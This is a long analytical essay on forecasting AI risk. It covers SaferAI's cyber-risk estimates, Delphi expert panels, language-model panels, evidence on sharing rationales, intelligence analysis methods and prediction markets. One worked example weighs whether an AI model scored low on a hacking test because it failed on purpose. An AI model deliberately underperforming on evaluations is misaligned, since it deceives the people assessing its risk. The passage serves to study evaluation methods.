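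The AI systems of late 2025 increased the modeled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They also warn that the method probably understates the risk where a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage.

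Another problem is that the benchmark has since become too easy. SaferAI picked Cybench partly because the best models still scored well below full marks. In July, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rejected it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* because models now solve about 93% of it. They prefer a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which still separates the best models. Experts would have to redo their estimates for the new test, because the old curve doesn't extend to the capability levels that current decisions concern.

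### Why not ask about the total?

Cybersecurity experts might give better estimates if SaferAI described a new model to them and asked how much damage it would do in a year. SaferAI treats most of its factors as independent, but they affect one another. If AI doubles the success rate of attacks and nothing else changes, damage doubles. But crime that pays twice as well attracts more criminals, and if the number of attempts also doubles, damage quadruples. Or frightened companies may improve their defences so much that damage hardly rises. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these effects, and can use anything else she knows about the model besides its benchmark scores.

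Narrow questions can also hide disagreement. If experts agree about every step but would still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that combines the steps. SaferAI built that model itself, so the experts' apparent consensus may leave out the most important dispute.

SaferAI's researchers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. Two experts asked about the total may imagine quite different attacks without realising it. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question down gave better estimates, but the researchers accept that they may lose this advantage when they combine the separate estimates. Their main defence is that they also want to know where the risk comes from, so that companies can choose safeguards to match.

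This is a good reason to estimate the parts, but it doesn't make the resulting total more accurate. An organiser can ask for both the parts and the total by adding one question. If the parts multiply out to $200 million and the experts' direct estimates centre on $2 billion, she can raise the gap for discussion before the second round. The model may leave out a type of attack, or the experts may not have thought through how many steps an attacker has to complete.

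### Why biological risk is harder

SaferAI started with cybercrime partly because it is so common. Even so, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of its worldwide cost, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Biological attacks are so rare that experts have few cases to learn from. The lack of recent attacks limits how high the risk without AI could be, but it provides little evidence of how far below that limit the risk is. An organiser would also struggle to write the kind of test questions Cooke's method needs.

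The benchmarks are also less useful. Language models mainly help with information, and many biological tests measure knowledge and planning, but an attacker also needs materials and hands-on laboratory skills. Anterola and colleagues find no agreed tests of how AI affects some of the later stages, which could matter most. An expert would therefore have to guess from written test results how much AI helps with physical work.

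They conclude that the evidence is too thin to defend a numerical threshold, and use the method to list what evidence is missing. They also note that extensive help with information may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical stages remain very difficult. But even a small increase matters when the potential harm is so large. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of then carrying it out. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance rises only from 0.2% to 0.8%, but expected deaths quadruple.

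### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study comparing 24 types of AI risk. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and other experts' anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

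The experts considered a future in which governments and companies take no further AI-specific precautions, and one in which they take practical, cost-effective ones. Without further precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Four of the risks that they considered most severe were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without further precautions | With practical precautions |
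|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The margins of error in the middle column overlap, so the order of these four means little. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may have been more likely to take part.

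The written reasons changed how the researchers treated one result. Experts gave a low rating to the risk that AI systems themselves might suffer. Their comments showed that many had struggled to apply a scale that covered only harm to people and institutions, and that some were expressing uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of the main charts and warned readers that the low rating did not mean the risk was unimportant. Someone with only the ratings would probably have put it at the bottom of the list.

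Reasons also helped explain why precautions might not be enough. One expert wrote that concentration of power would persist because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it. If so, better model filters will do little about the problem, and a regulator may need competition law instead.

The study's definition of "catastrophic" makes the main numbers hard to use without the reasons. It covers either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, it will cost $2.5 trillion over five years, and AI would have to increase that by only 4% to cause $100 billion in losses. An expert could think this quite likely and a million deaths from cyberattacks almost impossible. Saeri and colleagues accept that people may have had different types of harm in mind. A regulator who wants to act on the 21.0%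 figure would need to read the comments, or ask again about deaths and financial losses separately.

### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts. They instructed five copies of a model to each answer as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The copies gave estimates and reasons, another model summarised these anonymously, and the copies revised their estimates after seeing the summary.

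Nobody knows the true probability that a criminal group with a given AI model will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for failures that would rule the method out. They first tested it on questions with known answers, hiding one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both leading models in 2025, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

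The panels' accuracy also depended on the evidence they had. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates for two of the three benchmarks no longer rose with the true scores. Restoring the names raised the correlation above 0.9 on both.

They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AI's help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of one human panel, while Opus's was almost 13 points away from that same panel.

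In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, both AI panels estimated much smaller ransoms than the human experts did. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found an ambiguity in the question. According to the background material, 30% of victims pay, and the ransom is $550,000 when they do. Most of the models had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, but the question was about those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. If they had collected only numbers, they might have concluded that the models were bad at estimating ransoms.

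The tests on known scores offer limited reassurance, because estimating a missing score from similar ones is much easier than estimating how many criminals will use a new model. The panels agreed least with human experts on open-ended counts like this. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is also the situation a company faces when deciding whether to release its most capable model yet.

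Agreement with human experts doesn't prove accuracy, since the human panels disagreed with each other and nobody knows which was right. In the study of melting ice sheets, both AI panels gave median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming that were about half the human median. The correct figure isn't known, so the mistake could be the models' or the experts'.

The models' stated uncertainty is also unreliable. On the benchmark questions, their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Assigning different roles to copies of one model doesn't make their judgments independent. In the ransomware study, copies with different roles differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. Different models in the same role still differed by 4.4 points after the summary, so a company that wants a second opinion should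 ask a different model.

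## Does exchanging reasons make group estimates more accurate?

Asking a panel for reasons can be worthwhile even if no estimate changes, because the organiser may discover that many panellists misread the question. Supporters of the Delphi method usually also expect the estimates to become more accurate once panellists have written down their reasons and read everyone else's.

Reasons could help the person who writes them, the colleagues who read them, or the official who has to decide which forecast to believe. Each of these benefits can occur without the others, although people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all. A forecaster may learn nothing from writing out reasons that her colleagues find very useful, and a panel can be persuaded by reasons that are wrong.

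### Delphi's record

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate people's answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that simply talked, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

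Rowe and Wright also thought that many of these studies were poor tests. Experimenters had not controlled how much the panellists knew or what they saw between rounds, so the typical laboratory version differed from the Delphi its inventors intended. They suspected that a proper Delphi might do better. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that the few validation studies often left out the relevant conditions, so readers can't tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

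Most experimenters also can't recruit enough groups, because a Delphi panel of twenty people produces only one group answer per question. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculate that a fair comparison of five-person and nine-person panels would need 60 of each, or 840 people. The two earlier studies of panel size had at most seven observations per condition.

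The 12–2 score is even weaker evidence about whether exchanging reasons helps. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, reports that organisers pass on written rationales much more often now than in earlier decades. A panel that sees only the group's numbers can also improve its estimates.

### How numbers alone can help

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a long series of experiments at RAND with university students. The students estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, then revised their answers after seeing the group's median and spread. The median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80.

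Dalkey found an explanation for part of the improvement. The students who kept their first answers had usually been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true figure is 110. Two people who know something about the subject say 100 and 120, and three who are unsure say 200, 220 and 260, so the mean is 180. If the unsure three all move to 180, the mean falls to 152, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has heard an argument.

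Dalkey found that feedback moved people much more towards the group's median than towards the true answer, so their answers converged faster than they improved. A narrow spread of answers was a fairly good sign of an accurate median before any feedback, but the same spread came with a larger error afterwards. An organiser who wants to show a regulator how uncertain a panel is should therefore report the spread of the first round as well as the last.

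### Adding reasons to the numbers

Dalkey also ran an experiment to test directly whether sharing reasons improved accuracy. Students with outlying answers had to explain them to the rest, as in the four-questionnaire version of Delphi, while a control group saw only numbers. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Dalkey firmly concluded that writing and circulating reasons had not made the answers more accurate.

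This test was small, and it may have understated the value of exchanging reasons. The students had no special knowledge of African telephones, so they could offer one another little but guesses. Dalkey warned that "piling opinion on opinion" might soon stop helping. He added that hard information might have a different effect, which he had not tested. Specialists assessing an AI model often have hard information that their colleagues lack, such as a failed experiment or a flaw in a test.

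Rowe and Wright tried a more realistic task in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996). People forecast economic and political events, then revised their forecasts after seeing numbers, after seeing reasons, or with no feedback at all. Accuracy rose in all three conditions. At least some of what looks like a benefit of exchange may therefore come from thinking again. (Dalkey had found no such benefit. When his students answered a second time without feedback, their medians got worse at least as often as they got better.)

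In 2011, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues studied people who forecast Australian rules football matches. Better rationales tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, so the rationales contained useful information, but reading them had little effect on the final forecasts.

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, blame this kind of failure partly on people giving too little weight to the views of others. They propose getting panellists more involved, asking them for richer reasoning and making sure everyone evaluates it. This is plausible, but the later experiment by Bolger and colleagues suggests it may be difficult.

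In one study, 252 people answered ten short-term yes-or-no questions, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. After writing a rationale for each answer, they saw between 6 and 18 other answers with rationales, two-thirds of which always disagreed with their own. Even so, people changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and they changed for the better about as often as for the worse. Larger or more diverse sets of answers did not produce better results. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed their answers more often, but their accuracy did not improve more than other people's.

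Overload probably doesn't explain the results. When Belton and colleagues asked participants how demanding the task was, the median rating was 53 out of 100, slightly below what other researchers have found for video games. Participants could manage even panels of 19, though at that size they found diverse arguments more tiring than repeated ones.

The even balance of good and bad changes is a little better than it looks, because the majority was right at first on most of the questions. For example, if 70 of 100 first answers are right and five people switch in each direction, then 17% of the people who were wrong change their answers (5 of 30), compared with 7% of those who were right (5 of 70). Readers who were wrong therefore seem to have been more likely to change their answers. The reasons may have had some effect, or these readers may already have had doubts.

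The experiment was also harder for readers than a real panel would be. Someone who had answered correctly still saw a two-to-one majority against her, so following the majority would not have helped. In a real panel, most of the others would have agreed with her on most of these questions. Since everyone saw rationales, the experiment also can't show how people would have responded to the same answers alone.

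### One minute of talk

Conversation has worked better than written feedback in some experiments. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, ran an experiment with an audience of 5,180 at an event in Buenos Aires. People first wrote down their own answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

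Navajas and colleagues analysed the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers from these groups. People's own second answers improved by 31% on the questions they had discussed. On questions they had not discussed, averages of second answers were less than 3% more accurate than averages of first answers, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

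Four groups can beat 1,400 people because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If the average person is wrong by *b*, and people's answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the typical error of an average of *n* independent answers is:

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Suppose that people underestimate the tower's height by 60 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 120 metres. Averaging 1,400 people's estimates almost eliminates the random error, but the average is still typically off by about 60 metres. Now suppose that discussion reduces the shared error to 20 metres, and that the groups' answers have a standard deviation of 80 metres. The average of four groups' answers is then typically off by √(400 + 1,600), or about 45 metres.

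These figures are invented, but Navajas and colleagues found the same pattern. Discussion reduced the shared error and made the estimates within each group more alike. It also moved the groups' estimates further apart, which is why averaging several groups helps.

One group's answer, however, was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups were no more accurate than the average of ten people. This helps explain why the experiment's result differs from Dalkey's. He compared single five-person discussions with anonymous questionnaires, and the questionnaires were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions. Many boards and safety committees are also single groups, so the 49% figure should not reassure them.

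A company with thirty specialists could instead split them into six groups, let each group talk separately without having to make its members or the groups agree, and then ask everyone for a private estimate. In the Buenos Aires experiment, averages of private second answers were more accurate overall than averages of group answers. They were more accurate still when each private answer came from a different group, and the average of five such answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

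Some evidence suggests that people exchanged reasons in that minute rather than just haggling over numbers. Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups' answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. They also repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked how each group had decided. The students gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10, the highest rating of any explanation, though people may flatter themselves in such reports.

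In more recent experiments, described by Stafford in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had groups of four discuss their estimates in chatrooms, which left a written record. Some groups compared and combined their members' guesses, while others broke the problem into parts, for example by estimating how many storeys tall the Eiffel Tower is and how high a storey is. The more a group broke problems into parts, the more accurate it tended to be.

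In a second study, the researchers showed half the groups a short video with instructions to break the problem down, and the other half a video with instructions to share their estimates. The groups instructed to break the problem down did better by 0.26 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, one of these groups would beat a group instructed to share estimates about 57% of the time. Each set of instructions went to only 30 groups, which Stafford considers too few.

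This modestly supports SaferAI's practice of splitting a cyberattack into steps. But anyone can quickly check the height of a storey against a building they know, while a panel estimating how many criminals will use a new model has no such check. Discussion may lead the panel to agree on a false number.

In the Good Judgment Project, teamwork improved accuracy by roughly 10%. This is better evidence about real forecasts, because the randomly assigned teams had weeks or months to argue. But team members also shared news and saw one another's forecasts, so exchanging reasons may not explain the whole gain. The superforecaster teams' much larger lead is even weaker evidence, because the project had chosen their members for their past accuracy.

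### When a group makes errors worse

The standard objection to letting people influence one another is herding. If early answers are wrong and others copy them, the group becomes more confident without learning anything. In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked people factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year, and showed them other people's answers. According to the summary in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016), answers became less diverse and people more confident, but overall accuracy fell. Critics dispute this interpretation, and a similar study with different statistical tests found that more feedback improved group decisions.

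Girard and colleagues ran their own experiment with 52 students. Each question had a right answer, a wrong answer and the option "I am not sure", and the students could answer it ten times. Between rounds they saw how other people had answered, but not why. A right answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one nothing, and "I am not sure" earned 6. To earn the most tokens on average, a student should therefore have chosen "I am not sure" unless she was at least 60% confident in an answer.

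About half of the students who were unsure at first had the right answer by the end, compared with only about a quarter of those who began with the wrong answer. The group did worst on tricky questions, where a wrong answer seems obviously right. Seeing other people's answers made results worse on these questions, because so many of the others had confidently made the same mistake.

Release panels can face tricky questions too. Suppose a model gets a low score on a hacking test, and nine specialists conclude that it is harmless. The tenth knows that a faulty tool prevented the model from running its code. If the panel exchanges only numbers, her high risk estimate looks like an outlier, and she may lower it. If the panel exchanges reasons, she can show the others the error log.

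Exchanging reasons probably helps most when someone can demonstrate that an answer is right. Girard and colleagues note that one person with the right answer can often convince a whole group this way in mathematics and logic, but usually can't on questions of general knowledge. The claim that a test was broken resembles a question of mathematics or logic, while the prediction that a model will attract many more criminals resembles one of general knowledge. The difficulty of demonstrating such predictions may also explain why people can spend months discussing the chance of an AI catastrophe and barely change their estimates.

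Herding experiments in which people see only numbers are therefore a weak argument against exchanging reasons, and a better one against showing a panel only its median. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to be right to change their minds when the group is varied and the minority's opinion is protected. A specialist in the minority needs a chance to explain her view and colleagues who have to read the explanation.

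### Does writing reasons help the writer?

Writing a rationale might force a forecaster to notice that she has no evidence. It might also lead her to replace a good judgement with one that is easier to explain.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) found the second effect in *Thinking Too Much*. They had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55). When students first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11. In another experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

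Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't fully know what drives their preferences. When asked for reasons, they list whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit the list.

Dalkey saw something similar with facts. When the RAND team varied the time that students had for each question, the students' errors were smallest with about 30 seconds and slightly larger with one or two minutes.

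Judging jam is a poor model for estimating the risk of a cyberattack. A taster can judge jam well without knowing why, because she has eaten a lot of it, but nobody has similar experience with AI disasters. A security specialist who can't explain her estimate may have no good grounds for it. Still, some assessors have used the model daily for weeks, and they may have noticed things they can't put into words.

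An organiser can learn whether writing out reasons helps her own panel by collecting private estimates before and after people write, then scoring both sets on questions with known outcomes. The chatroom researchers asked individuals to break the problem into parts by themselves, and the average of their answers was less accurate than the answers of groups that did it together. The benefit seems to have come partly from other people correcting the breakdown.

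### Judging a forecast by its reasons

Even if rationales don't help the panel, they may help a decision-maker judge which forecasters to trust, particularly when the forecasters have no track record.

*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to analyse rationales from several forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared the event with similar past cases and weighed considerations that pointed in different directions. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made rationales look more like those of the best forecasters. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) could predict forecasters' skill from their language alone.

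Such signs are better evidence of a writer's general skill than of the accuracy of any one forecast. Suppose good forecasters mention similar past cases in 70% of their rationales, and poor ones in 40%. If a regulator starts with even odds that an unknown specialist is good, one rationale that mentions past cases raises the probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. If the specialist mentions them in all of five rationales, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds that the specialist is good rise to (0.7 / 0.4)⁵, or about 16 to 1. A regulator can therefore learn much more about a specialist's skill from a large set of old rationales than from one page about one release.

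Persuasiveness is a worse guide to accuracy. On one of Bolger and colleagues' ten questions, people changed their answers unusually often after reading the rationales, mostly from right to wrong. An event may not happen even when there were good arguments that it would, so a reader can't tell from one outcome whether the argument was bad or the forecaster was unlucky.

Asking forecasters how confident they are doesn't identify the best ones either. Dalkey's students rated their own competence or confidence on each question, and those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate than the whole group. But when the group's average rating was high, the group's answer tended to be closer to the truth, even among questions on which the answers were equally spread out. A regulator could therefore ask thirty specialists to rate how well they can answer each question, and treat a low average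 as a rough warning that the estimate is weak, without reading any explanations.

She might also ask an AI system to read the rationales for her, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a reason for caution about which system she uses. In that study, debate helped human judges correct their mistakes when choosing between two competing statements, while weaker AI models did not benefit in the same way.

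The signs of a good forecaster in a written rationale are also easy to fake. The tournament volunteers had no reason to mention past cases except that they found them useful. If a company learns that a regulator gives more weight to rationales that cite past cases, it can have a language model add past cases and counterarguments to its own. The regulator would then have to check whether the cases are similar to the current one, which takes knowledge of the subject.

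## What intelligence agencies learned from structured analysis and crowd forecasts

Intelligence agencies have struggled with a similar choice between numbers and reasons for decades. Their analysts have to judge whether a country is secretly building a nuclear weapon, or whether the man in a walled compound is Osama bin Laden. Such questions have few precedents, much of the evidence is secret, and the officials who act on the answer want to know why they should believe it. An AI company assessing an unreleased model is in a similar position, except that it can usually run another test.

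American intelligence agencies taught analysts to set out their reasoning in fixed steps and ran a prediction market among their own staff. In experiments, the best-known set of steps did not make people's judgments more accurate. The market produced good forecasts, but hardly any intelligence reports cited them.

### Scoring the evidence against each explanation

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. They spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Congress required American agencies to use them.

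The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Heuer worried that analysts look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In ACH, analysts list every plausible explanation and concentrate on the evidence against each one.

Suppose a new AI model gets a low score on a hacking test, and the company wants to know why. An analyst puts the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows. She then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent):

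| Evidence | The model lacks the skill | A faulty tool stopped it | It failed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| It got a low score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It solved similar tasks last week | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| The logs show no errors | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Its written reasoning shows no plan to fail | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −2 | −1 |

She can delete the first row, because it fits all three explanations equally well. She then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation and picks the one with the least against it. Finally, she checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful ratings, and lists future findings that would change her mind.

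In this example, ACH favours deliberate failure. A calculation with probabilities gives a different answer. Suppose that before seeing the last three pieces of evidence, the analyst would have given the explanations probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. She multiplies each of these by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that explanation were true:

Lacks the skill: 0.60 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.054

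Faulty tool: 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.035

Failed on purpose: 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.011

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives 54%, 35% and 11%, so deliberate failure ranks last. It ranked first under ACH because the method ignores how plausible each explanation was to begin with. An explanation can rank first in ACH simply because little of the available evidence could have counted against it.

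### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then used it. The others worked however they liked and were trained afterwards.

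The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of an invented region's population. They also received 12 facts about the man, such as whether he had a job, and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Their probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have totaled 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

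Both groups did worse than if they had ignored all the information and written 25% four times, which would have given an average error of 13.5 points. Simply copying the tribes' shares of the population would have reduced that to 9.5 points. ACH includes no guidance on using such shares, and only 3 of the 25 analysts using it took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it.

The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at judging which facts were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But analysts in the ACH group who judged this well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who judged it badly.

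Simple arithmetic after the analysts had finished helped more. If an analyst's four probabilities add up to 120%, for example, subtracting 5 points from each brings the total to 100%. Corrections like this reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's corrected answers reduced it to 9, and averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of that benefit.

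That result is modest, because copying the population shares would also have given an error of about 9 points. Averaging can also reduce error when the answers reflect no knowledge. If enough people answered at random, their corrected average would be close to 25% for each tribe, with an error of about 13.5 points. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with random answers. This shows that the analysts did know something, though it was easier to see in the average than in any one person's numbers.

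The experiment gave everyone the four possible answers, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. Real evidence is also often unreliable. But Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem should work on a murky one. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 people worked with evidence of varying reliability, and ACH again brought no advantage. An earlier study of 24 people found that ACH reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis, but not among those with some.

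### Is a visible method useful anyway?

Welton Chang and other critics object that structured techniques warn against bias in only one direction. Suppose an analyst is right 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. If her training warns her only about overconfidence, she may start saying 75%, which would make her forecasts worse.

The other objection is that each added step requires another judgement, which people may make inconsistently. Suppose two analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against explanation A, and three count more strongly against explanation B. Both give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second reserves −2 for near-proof, so gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

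Defenders of ACH can answer that, accuracy aside, the table lets a supervisor see which explanations the analyst considered and which evidence she relied on. This defence is reasonable and resembles the argument for safety cases, but it requires the table to match the analyst's actual reasoning. In the British experiment, it often did not. Only 1 of the 25 analysts using ACH applied the rating scale consistently, and 9 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their revised table. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose workings the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched those workings.

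The tables did at least let Dhami and colleagues discover the mismatches. A reviewer at an AI company could also compare each table with the conclusion and send back any that disagree. If nobody does this, the company will keep tables that give a false picture of how its staff reached their decisions.

### Building an argument as a group

IARPA, which had sponsored the public forecasting tournament, also tried to crowdsource reasoning. Its CREATE programme paid several research teams to build online systems where groups could work through problems and write reports together. *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* describes one such platform and a large study of whether professional analysts produced better-reasoned reports with it than with their usual tools. This goal differs from accuracy, because a well-reasoned report can still be wrong.

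In another CREATE system, BARD, a small group builds a shared probability model. Members draw a diagram of which facts affect which others and estimate the probabilities, and software calculates what those estimates imply. Members work alone before seeing one another's work, much as in a Delphi study.

Such a model can prevent double-counting of evidence, which ACH does nothing to stop. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a country has a secret weapons programme at 1 to 4. She receives two reports of a test site, each four times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80%. If both came from the same informant, the second adds nothing and the odds rise only to 4 to 4, or 50%. An ACH table would list the two reports in separate rows. An AI safety panel could make the same mistake if several specialists cited different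 write-ups of one experiment.

BARD's main controlled test used invented problems whose correct answers the researchers could calculate. Teams using the system did much better than people working alone with ordinary office software. But the teams had more people as well as better software, so the result doesn't show how much the probability model itself contributed. In a real release decision, the group would also have to supply probabilities that nobody knows.

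### The market inside the agencies

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence staff could also trade on a prediction market on their classified network. They bet points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts, and that these were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports.

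The comparison behind that finding was difficult because the reports seldom contained numbers. A typical report might say that a country would be "more at risk" of violence and that its authors "cannot rule out" a clash between two groups. Researchers turned 99 such statements from 41 reports into questions for the market. They then asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability that each report implied.

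The market's probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42. The market had newer information, but the gap remained large (30 against 39) when the readers also took recent events into account. But of 35 events that the market had put at between 20% and 40%, only 4 happened, so a regulator who acted on every price above 20 cents would have had many false alarms.

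A later reanalysis of the same data found that the probabilities the five readers attributed to the reports were strongly correlated with the forecasts they had written down before opening each one. The accuracy attributed to the reports therefore depended partly on who had read them, with Brier scores ranging from 0.145 for the best reader to 0.362 for the worst. The readers' own forecasts, made alone, were about as accurate as the market's. So the original study doesn't establish that the market was more accurate than the agencies' experts.

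The study shows that the reports' wording conveyed little about probability. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports differed by at least 50 percentage points. Some of this disagreement arose because the reports weren't written to answer those exact questions.

The reports' reasoning seems to have been more useful than their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from what a report implied after reading it, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that skilled readers can learn from an argument even when they reject its conclusion, whereas they could only accept or ignore a bare number.

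### Why hardly anyone used the forecasts

The market closed in 2020 when its funding ran out. One person involved estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited it only 10 to 20 times in ten years. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or the public tournament, and sorted the obstacles they mentioned into five groups:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
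|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Part of the bureaucratic problem was that no office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took on the job and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent service was outside its research mission. Analysts also had little to gain from citing the market. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would fear a system that recorded where they had been wrong. A former analyst said he had assumed the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job.

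The low figure for transparency is weaker evidence against requiring reasons than it seems. Few interviewees blamed the failure on unexplained numbers, but they had been asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which invites answers about budgets and sponsors. One interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, and Samotin and colleagues counted this under lack of interest rather than transparency.

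They also asked officials what information should accompany a crowd forecast in a report. Most answers were about the method, such as how the platform worked and where its information came from. Other officials wanted to know who the forecasters were or how accurate they had been. Only a few asked for the evidence or reasoning behind the forecast itself, so many officials apparently cared more about whether to trust the crowd than about its arguments.

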